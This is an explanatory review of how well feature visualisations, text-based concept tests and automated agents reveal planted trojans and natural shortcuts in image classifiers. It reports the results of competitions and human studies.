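A team led by Yun set the new record. They retrained an image generator to produce patches, much as in the earlier study, and added a penalty for patches that resemble the intended class. They also used differences between the outputs of the trojaned network and a clean one. FEUD came second, according to MIT CSAIL's *Challenges and Prizes*. It synthesises a patch, has a model describe it in words, and has a diffusion model redraw it to fit the description. TextCAVs, which names cues in words without producing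 an image, came third. Prototype Generation, the only one of the four featured entries to use class images, came last.

Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, give FEUD's results for each trigger, which average 45%, so Prototype Generation must have scored no higher than that. FEUD averaged 59% on patches and 63% on natural objects, but 12.5% on styles, exactly what guessing would give. FEUD's description for the jaguar style, which makes the network answer "vizsla" (a breed of dog), suggests one reason. It described a dog standing in the grass with a toy, so the search had apparently found the class itself instead of the trigger. The diffusion model then turned this mistake into realistic pictures of dogs.

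The secret triggers are a harder test of discovery than the survey, because the entrants had no list of options to choose from. They did know which four classes had a trojan and that each trigger was a natural object. The table lists their guesses.

| Entry | Lawn mower (trigger: spoon) | Drum (carrot) | Coho salmon (chair) | Punching bag (potted plant) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yun's retrained generator | Wooden spoon | Carrot | Chair | Flowerpot |
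| TextCAVs | Spoon | Carrot | Chair | Potted plant |
| Prototype Generation | Spoon | Carrot | Chair | Christmas tree |
| FEUD | Spoon | Basket | Chair | Potted plant |
| SNAFUE | Spoon | Barrel | White dog | Boxing gloves |

The organisers accepted "wooden spoon" and "flowerpot", so 15 of the 20 guesses were right. Two entries identified all four triggers, and three could be identified from class images. These results are much better than the crowd's, even though the chair trojan worked in only 17.6% of photographs. But the entrants were specialists who could spend months on four classes, and the contest allowed them to use anything in addition to their pictures.

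Some of the guesses counted as wrong in the contest may still describe shortcuts the network uses. Photographs of punching bags probably often show boxing gloves, so the network may well use gloves as evidence for a punching bag. Testing this would require pasting boxing gloves into other photographs.

### Strong features that hide weaker ones

Tagade and Rumbelow, who developed Prototype Generation, noted in the competition report that maximising the class score tended to hide subtler features, such as trojans, behind the stronger natural features of the class. This finding is relevant to all class images.

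Suppose that a second wheel would add 2 points to the "lawn mower" score and a spoon would add 1. If the picture has room for one more object, the search will add the wheel. The spoon may never appear, even though adding one to a photograph would raise the score. The arm in the dumbbell score with eleven features shrank for the same reason. The usual practice of keeping the highest-scoring pictures makes the spoon even less likely to appear, because a picture with a spoon instead of a second wheel scores lower. For the survey, Casper and colleagues produced 100 images with each method and kept the best ten.

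To counter this, Tagade and Rumbelow replaced the class score with an objective based on cosine similarity, which measures how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction, regardless of their magnitude. They also rewarded variety among the images. They report that the stronger features still tended to dominate, and that revealing a trojan reliably would probably take larger batches of images and careful tuning of the variety reward. Someone auditing 1,000 classes would not know the right setting for each one.

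They kept the prior weak to avoid features that look sensible to a person but do not reflect what the network has learned. Finding three of the four secret triggers is a good result for such a method. It came last on the twelve known triggers, which suggests that the crowd found its images harder to read than the people who made them did. However, a person who can study a network for longer may also find more by other means.

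### Naming the cue in words

*TextCAVs* (Nicolson, Gal and Noble, 2024) tests concepts described by a word or a sentence, so no one has to interpret a picture. It builds on the TCAV method of Kim and colleagues, which needs a set of example pictures for every concept.

It relies on CLIP, which encodes texts and pictures as lists of numbers in the same space. The researchers train a linear conversion h from CLIP's numbers to the classifier's activations, and another conversion g in the opposite direction. For a picture, they can compare the converted numbers with the classifier's actual activations. A text has no activations in the classifier, so they convert it there and back and require the result to match the original. The sensitivity of class k to a text t is then

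S_k(t) = w_k · h(E(t))

where E(t) is CLIP's encoding of the text and w_k is the list of weights that turns the last layer's activations into the score of class k. The calculation needs no photographs once h has been trained, so a user can test thousands of words and rank them.

To find trojans automatically, the competition entry ranked words by the trojaned network's sensitivity minus that of a clean ImageNet network. Ranking by the trojaned network's sensitivity alone would normally put words that belong to the class at the top. Suppose that both networks have a sensitivity of 0.9 to "grass" for the class "lawn mower", while the sensitivity to "spoon" is 0.6 in the trojaned network and 0.1 in the clean one. The difference is 0 for "grass" and 0.5 for "spoon", so "spoon" ranks higher.

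Nicolson and colleagues also tested TextCAVs on a more realistic fault. They used MIMIC-CXR, a large collection of chest radiographs with written reports, and trained a network to recognise the absence of findings and four conditions, including atelectasis (a collapse of part or all of a lung). For a second, biased network, they removed all patients with atelectasis but no support device, such as a tube or a pacemaker, so that every remaining patient with atelectasis had a device.

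They took 5,000 sentences from the reports, ranked them for each class and labelled the top 50.

| Atelectasis | Standard network | Biased network |
|---|---|---|
| Top 50 sentences about support devices | 13 | 44 |
| Share of the top 50 related to atelectasis | 56% | 4% |
| AUC on the ordinary test radiographs | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| AUC on test radiographs with the same bias | Not reported | 0.81 |

Tubes and similar equipment appear in 44 of the 50 sentences, so the list reveals the bias more plainly than the maps of Adebayo and colleagues or the class images above revealed a planted cue. The higher AUC on the biased test set suggests that the network did use the devices.

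The standard network's 13 sentences are harder to judge. The network may have learned a weaker version of the same shortcut, since patients with a collapsed lung often need a device. But one of its top five sentences describes both a catheter and atelectasis, so a sentence can rank highly because of the disease and still count as being about a device. A hospital with only one network would have no comparison to help it decide whether 13 out of 50 is suspicious.

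The method also tests only cues that the reports mention. The reports mention tubes because doctors look for them, but are unlikely to mention the style of the lettering on a laterality marker, which DeGrave and colleagues found to be a shortcut in networks that detect COVID-19.

### Recognising that a network is unusual

An auditor might check whether a network's explanations look unusual before asking what it has learned. In *Auditing Visualizations*, Denain and Steinhardt (2022) tested whether explanation methods give different explanations for anomalous networks, which they define as networks that differ from a reference set of normal ones. They used 12 normal and 24 altered ResNet-50s. The reference set of several normal networks provides the baseline that Adebayo and colleagues did not report.

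The tests covered attribution methods and one form of synthesis, the caricature. A caricature starts from a photograph and exaggerates what one layer of the network responds to in it. Unlike a class image, it depends on that photograph, so it cannot show a trigger that no available photograph contains.

The methods detected drastic changes, such as adversarial training or training that makes a network rely on shape instead of texture. They had difficulty detecting subtler ones, such as leaving out part of the training data. They also generally failed to identify the inputs that caused the unusual behaviour, such as images with a trigger. An auditor could therefore learn that a network behaves unusually without learning which cue to test. Denain and Steinhardt did not examine class images, so the results don't carry over directly to them.

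In January 2026, Reese and colleagues reported on a much larger effort, TrojAI, a research programme of the American intelligence agencies that ran competitions for detecting trojans in networks for images, text and other data. One of the two main approaches was trigger inversion, which searches for an input pattern that forces the network to give a particular answer and, like TABOR, is a form of synthesis. Reese and colleagues call it arguably the most successful approach in the competitions, particularly as the networks grew larger.

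Success there meant that a program could distinguish trojaned networks from clean ones. The program did not have to produce a trigger that a person could recognise, so a good detection score is weak evidence of how often somebody would discover the cue. FEUD began as an attempt to make the recovered triggers readable.

False positives remained a problem throughout TrojAI. Reese and colleagues describe "natural trojans", weaknesses that arise when a network learns a shortcut from ordinary data, such as associating cows with grass. If trigger inversion produced grass for the cow class of a clean network, that would count as a false positive in the competition, but it would be a correct result in a search for shortcuts. Some of TrojAI's false positives may be of this kind, so the programme's error rates cannot be used as false-alarm rates for shortcut detection.

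### From forks to arms

A fork in photographs labelled "cicada" differs from an arm beside a dumbbell in several ways, some of which raise the miss rate while others lower it.

Networks usually learn trojans very strongly, so Casper and colleagues warn that real faults may be much harder to find. The training data make such strong learning plausible. Relabelling one in 1,500 of the 1.2 million photographs gives the "cicada" class about 800 photographs containing a fork, alongside roughly 1,200 of real cicadas. About 40% of the class would then show a fork, compared with the 20% of horse photographs that carried the copyright tag. In this respect, the benchmark understates how often people would miss a natural shortcut.

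Some evidence on weak triggers comes from language models. In one TrojAI test on models that answer questions about a text, detectors did almost as well when the triggers worked less often. In another, on larger language models, four detectors that had been perfect on strong triggers varied widely on weak ones, and the worst fell to roughly chance. That test included only 12 models with weak triggers, and neither test involved images. In the benchmark's own results, natural objects were easier to find than styles, which shows that detection doesn't depend only on a trigger's strength.

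Natural shortcuts are easier to miss than cues that look out of place. A person who sees a fork in a picture of an insect will suspect a fault, but may see an arm next to a dumbbell or water under a boat without thinking of it as a cue, because it looks normal there.

However, the search may favour the natural cue. The trojaned network learned cicadas and forks from separate photographs, so the two compete for space in a class image, and the fork can be left out. The dumbbell and the arm appear together in training, so a neuron could respond to a hand gripping a bar, and the search would then produce both. The arm could even be one of the strong natural features that hide weaker ones. The benchmark may therefore overstate how often class images fail to show a natural cue at all.

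Methods designed for trojans face a further problem, because several of them rely on the trigger being foreign to the ordinary training photographs. In the TextCAVs example, subtracting the sensitivity of a clean network made the spoon stand out but also removed the grass. A natural shortcut comes from the ordinary photographs, so a second network trained on them will probably have it too, and the subtraction cancels it. Yun's method also uses a clean network, so both entries that found all four secret triggers had help that is of little use against natural shortcuts.

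Filters against the class itself can have the same effect. SNAFUE discards any real picture if the classifier ranks the intended class among its ten most likely answers. The network examined by Neuhaus and colleagues labelled six out of ten bird feeders "hummingbird", and SNAFUE would have discarded all six. Such a filter is more likely to remove stronger shortcuts. Without these aids, the miss rate on natural shortcuts would probably be higher than the competition suggests.

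Casper and colleagues also ran SNAFUE on an ImageNet network without trojans. For every class, they looked for pictures that would make the network confuse it with one of the five classes it resembled most. A picture of a cat could make the network classify an envelope as a carton, and a picture of a young child could make it classify a bicycle built for two as a tricycle. They attribute both errors to biases in the training data. A child near a tricycle is much more like an arm near a dumbbell than a fork near a cicada is, although the researchers did not count the children in the training photographs.

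The SNAFUE researchers also tried to reproduce all nine cases they knew of in which pasting an object into an image had changed an ImageNet network's answer, including the three from *Activation Atlas*. SNAFUE found effective pictures in every case, and in most cases they resembled the object used by the earlier researchers. This is the closest thing to a discovery rate for cues that nobody planted. It is probably too favourable, because the researchers specified which two classes to compare, and people using similar tools had already found all nine cues.

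A planted cue could imitate a natural shortcut more closely. Experimenters could train several networks on dumbbell photographs, with an arm in none, half or nearly all of each network's training images, and measure how much each network relies on the arm by erasing it. They would then show class images from every network to people who had not been told about the arms, and ask them to describe anything that might mislead the classifier, without giving them a list of options. Responses to the networks trained without arms would give a false-alarm rate, which the trojan benchmark lacks.

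## Whether people can read the pictures correctly

A method can display the right cue and still fail if the viewer doesn't identify it correctly. The trojan survey could not separate this failure from a failure of the method itself. In other experiments that examine viewers more closely, researchers first measure what a network responds to, then show people the pictures and count the correct answers.

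### Huskies, wolves and snow

The most favourable result comes from Ribeiro and colleagues (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?* They deliberately trained a bad classifier to separate wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs in which every wolf had snow in the background and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like.

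The explanations came from LIME, an attribution method that the same paper introduced. LIME divides a photograph into patches, hides different combinations of them and records the classifier's output each time. It then fits a weighted sum to these outputs and displays the patches with the largest weights.

The participants were 27 graduate students who had taken a graduate course in machine learning. They saw ten photographs with the classifier's answers. The classifier got eight right and misclassified a husky in snow and a wolf without snow. The students said whether they trusted the classifier and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same photographs with LIME's explanations and answered again. Three evaluators decided by majority whether each student had mentioned snow, the background or something equivalent.

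| | Before the explanations | After the explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Mentioned snow or the background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |

The improvement is large, but the study had no control group. The students saw the same ten photographs twice, and the presence of snow matched the classifier's answer in all ten, so some students might have noticed the pattern the second time without any explanation. They also did not judge a sound classifier, so the study cannot show how many would have blamed the background even when the classifier did not rely on it.

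Snow is also an unusually easy cue. It has a name and lies outside the animal, and almost half of the students suspected it from the start. The copyright tag, by comparison, appeared in only a fifth of the horse photographs. In the blinded study by Adebayo and colleagues, whose cues included a blur, heatmaps lowered the median rating of a faulty network by only one point out of five.

Even "snow" may not be quite the right name. If the classifier responds to any light area at the bottom of the picture, pale sand would have the same effect. A student who wrote "snow" was counted as correct but might not have predicted that.

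### Predicting what a unit responds to

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) tested how well people understand synthesised images of units inside InceptionV1. A unit here is a feature map, a group of neurons that respond to the same pattern at different positions in the image.

Each trial concerned one unit. One side of the screen showed nine reference images that activated the unit strongly, and the other side showed nine that activated it least. Between them were two new photographs, one from each end of the unit's range. The participant chose the photograph that would activate the unit strongly, rated their confidence from 1 to 3, and then saw the right answer. The reference images were synthesised in some trials and ordinary photographs in others, and some trials had no reference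 images.

Ten people familiar with such networks took part in the first experiment, which covered 45 units. They were right in 82% of the trials with synthesised images and 92% of those with photographs. Without reference images, they were close to the 50% expected from guessing. If participants guessed whenever they didn't recognise the pattern, they recognised it in 64% of the trials with synthesised images and 84% of those with photographs. The second experiment had 23 participants, 13 of them lay people. With the same arrangement of images, they were right in 72% of the trials with synthesised images and 91% of those with photographs. Lay people did about as well as specialists.

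The researchers designed the task to maximise performance, so the figures are closer to an upper limit than to an average. Participants could also find the answer by elimination. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, ran a similar task on two other networks, but replaced the strongly activating references with photographs from the middle of the activation range, which contain almost no information about the unit. Accuracy was 60.0% among 62 participants on one network and 53.6% among 46 on the other, rather than the expected 50%. Participants could evidently reject the photograph that resembled the weakly activating references without knowing what the unit responds to.

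The task has another weakness as a test for shortcuts. Suppose a unit responds to dumbbells, but a viewer thinks it responds to arms. The photographs that activate it usually show both, so the viewer would still choose the right photograph.

### Covering part of a photograph

Much the same team, led by Zimmermann and Borowski, addressed this weakness in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021). They took a photograph that strongly activated a unit and made two copies, each with a square patch over part of it. One copy had the patch where it reduced the activation most, and the other had it where it reduced the activation least. Participants saw nine reference images and chose the copy they thought would activate the unit more. Someone who thought a dumbbell unit responded to arms would now tend to choose the copy that showed the arm and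 hid the dumbbell.

The study used 323 crowd workers, with 50 in each of the main conditions. The next table compares the results with those of the first experiment by Borowski and colleagues.

| Reference images | Choosing between two photographs | Choosing between two covered copies |
|---|---|---|
| Synthesised images | 82% | 67% to 68% |
| Photographs | 92% | 66% to 67% |
| None | Close to 50% | 60% |

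Guessing would be right 50% of the time, and people who saw no references were right 60% of the time. The synthesised images raised accuracy by about eight percentage points, to 68%, but did not help significantly more than photographs did. Zimmermann and Borowski also did the task themselves and beat the crowd workers by only one to six points.

Photographs lost their advantage over synthesised images when participants had to separate things that occur together. This fits the warning by Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert that dataset photographs contain misleading correlations. But if synthesised images isolated causes in a form that people could use, participants should have done better with them than with photographs.

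Simple rules did nearly as well as the pictures. Always choosing the copy with the more visible main object would have been right 63% of the time. Participants' choices also agreed more with a program that predicts where people look than with any other simple rule the researchers checked for agreement. These rules work because many units respond to something in the main object. They would mislead someone looking for a shortcut, who might assume that covering the horse matters more than covering the tag.

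*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes a version of the covering task with 174 participants, several visualisation conditions and three networks. Both the visualisation and the network affected how often participants answered correctly.

### From units to class images

All these experiments concern units inside a network. A class image comes with a name, which could make it easier to read. Someone looking at an image for "dumbbell" knows what should be there and only has to notice what does not belong. But the name may also lead the viewer to see every vague shape as part of a dumbbell. A class image may also mix more patterns than an image for one unit, because a class score depends on many units at once.

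In the trojan survey, the gap between class images and neuron images depended on the prior, so results for one can't simply be converted into results for the other. Therefore, neither the 82% nor the 68% is an estimate of how often people would read a class image correctly.

Synthesised images may also be legible partly because they produce such extreme activations. Borowski and colleagues found that their synthesised images activated the units about ten times as strongly as natural images did. When they stopped the search at a natural level of activation, the images hardly resembled anything meaningful. If class images behave in the same way, viewers can read them only when they produce activations well above natural levels.

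### Looking for the biases of a classifier

In *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?*, Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022) asked people to identify which attributes a classifier used. They generated pictures of two invented animals made of blocks. A Peeky's legs are drawn in towards the middle of its body, and a Stretchy's are pushed outwards. Where the leg positions of the two overlapped, Stretchies were more often red and Peekies more often blue. Clear examples of Peekies also had mostly cubic blocks, while clear Stretchies had mostly rounded ones. The background colour and the animal's posture were unrelated to the class.

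The generator could change one attribute without changing the others, which allowed an exact intervention test. Changing the legs reversed the classifier's prediction in 41.7% of cases, compared with 7.1% for colour, 3.9% for block shape and 2.6% for background.

Each participant used one of three displays. The simplest was a grid of 50 pictures, sorted into five columns by the classifier's score, with no explanation. Another showed counterfactuals, versions of a picture that the researchers had altered to raise or lower its score. Their network could run backwards, so it needed no separate image generator. It turned a picture x into a list of features z = φ(x) and calculated the score as w · z + b. Adding a multiple of the weights to the features and reversing the network gives the altered picture:

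x̃ = φ⁻¹(z + αw)

This changes the score by α(w · w). For example, with w = (3, 4) and α = 0.2, the score rises by 5. The result resembles a synthesised class image that starts from a real example. The last display highlighted regions of sample pictures to show "concepts", which are patterns that a program had found in the network's activations.

Participants marked each of five attributes as relevant or irrelevant, so guessing would be right half the time. The researchers excluded 48 of the 240 participants for misunderstanding the task or copying their answers, which left 192. The table gives the share of correct answers.

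| Attribute | Correct answer | Simple grid | Counterfactuals | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legs | Relevant | 86% | 100% | 46% |
| Animal colour | Relevant | 59% | 82% | 32% |
| Block shape | Relevant | 93% | 90% | 32% |
| Background | Irrelevant | 96% | 79% | 19% |
| Posture | Irrelevant | 70% | 71% | 32% |
| All five | | 81% | 85% | 32% |

Over all five attributes, the counterfactuals were not significantly better than the grid. They reduced misses for colour from 41% to 18%, but raised false alarms for background from 4% to 21%.

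Many participants missed the colour because they expected a relevant attribute to fit every picture. One reasoned that colour could not matter because there were blue animals of both kinds. Someone reasoning this way would also dismiss most real shortcuts, including the horse tag, which most horse pictures lacked.

The false alarms for the background had a different cause: participants saw the pictures accurately but drew the wrong conclusion from them. The counterfactuals did change the background, though only about a tenth as much as the animal's colour. Of the 21 participants who noticed this change, 12 concluded that the background was relevant, while 9 judged the change too small to matter.

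The participants' answer is defensible, because changing the background reversed the classifier's prediction nearly as often as changing the block shape did. Sixt and colleagues count the background as irrelevant because its effect had no consistent direction. It explained less than 1% of the variation in how the score changed, compared with 31% for shape. A lay participant asked how relevant the background was "for the system" is unlikely to have distinguished between consistent and inconsistent effects.

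Participants who were shown the concepts did worse than chance on every attribute. They expected the display to highlight all of a relevant feature and nothing else, but it often highlighted the whole animal, which could have meant its colour, shape or legs.

### Expected names and missing names

Sixt and colleagues gave their participants a list of attributes, but someone examining an ordinary classifier has to name the attribute without one. Colin and colleagues tested this too. They took features from six networks and, for each feature, showed people a synthesised image, nine photographs and nine heatmaps. In one experiment, participants described the feature in their own words and rated their confidence out of 5. The researchers then used CLIP to measure how well each description matched the highlighted parts of the photographs.

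The typical match between descriptions and pictures was between 0.25 and 0.27 for each network. A description paired with the pictures of an unrelated feature would score about 0.19, and the best descriptions reached 0.35. People therefore learned something from the pictures, but often not enough to describe the feature precisely. They were most confident about the features of DINOv2, a network trained without labels, although their descriptions of those features agreed least with one another and had the second-lowest match. Six networks are too few to establish how confidence relates to accuracy, and CLIP may undervalue a correct description of a texture, but the published examples include features that people named confidently and wrongly.

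One mistake is to name an expected cue that the network does not use. In the study by Sixt and colleagues, about 30% of the people given the simple grid called the animal's posture relevant, perhaps because it would help a person.

People can also make the opposite mistake and overlook a cue that has no common name. In the trojan survey, participants recognised hardly any of the styles, such as elephant skin, even though the right answer was among the options. Borowski and colleagues report that the hardest units seemed to respond to features that match no human concept. A class image of a dog, like a heatmap, can look right even if the network uses only the texture of the fur.

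Naming the wrong cue does less harm than overlooking a real one, provided that somebody tests the named cue. Editing it would leave the classifier's score unchanged, which would expose the mistake. An overlooked cue is never tested this way.

### Language models in place of the viewer

Language models that accept images can inspect far more pictures than a person can, but it is still unclear whether they read them better. A limited search up to October 2026 found no study that gave people and a language model the same class images or heatmaps and compared how often each named a planted cue. The trojan survey made this comparison between people and CLIP, and CLIP did worse, but CLIP can only match pictures with words it is given.

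Carnemolla and colleagues tested DEXTER's written reports on classifiers that estimate a person's age group from a photograph. Some had been trained on data with too many men in one age group and too many women in the other. GPT-4o mini captioned 50 synthesised images for each class and then wrote a report from the captions. People rated the reports 4.0 out of 5 on average, but the researchers had told them about the biases beforehand, so the ratings do not show whether the model would have found a bias that people missed. Adding the main cue from a report to the image prompt raised the classifier's response, which is better evidence for the reports.

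In *A Novel Framework for Automated Explain Vision Model Using Vision-Language Models* (2025), language models and human annotators used heatmaps to score whether a classifier focused on the right object. The annotators' scores had a correlation of 0.54 with GPT-4o mini's and 0.50 with Gemini 1.5 Flash's, compared with 0.71 among the annotators themselves. The models therefore did not fully reproduce human judgement, and even perfect agreement would not show that they could spot a shortcut.

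*Black Sheep in the Herd* (2025) makes a stronger claim for automation. Its program for finding spurious attributes did as well as human inspection or better, and the paper criticises human inspection for producing false positives. But the comparison measures how well a recognition model performs after the attributes found by each method are removed, not how many of those attributes the model used.

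The most promising approach has the language model test explanations as well as describe pictures. Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*, built an agent that guesses which attribute a classifier relies on, generates or edits images to test the guess, and revises it if the scores do not fit. In one run, it first concluded that a model recognised teddy bears by an educational setting. Test images of a child playing with the bear then scored highest, so the agent changed its explanation.

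The researchers tested the agent on 130 models with 18 kinds of planted reliance. Each model lowers an object detector's score when a chosen attribute is missing. For example, if the model halves the score, a vase that scores 0.8 with flowers scores 0.4 without them. The agent did better when it could test and revise its conclusions. It also reported that YOLOv8, a network that locates objects in street scenes, relies on crosswalks to detect pedestrians.

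These systems used language models from 2024, so newer models may well read pictures better. The agent's main advantage over a person looking at a heatmap is that it checks its answer, and a person with an image editor could do the same. The agent's benchmark favours cues that are easy to put into words, such as colour, material and background. An agent that guesses in words could overlook a texture that has no name, just as a person would.
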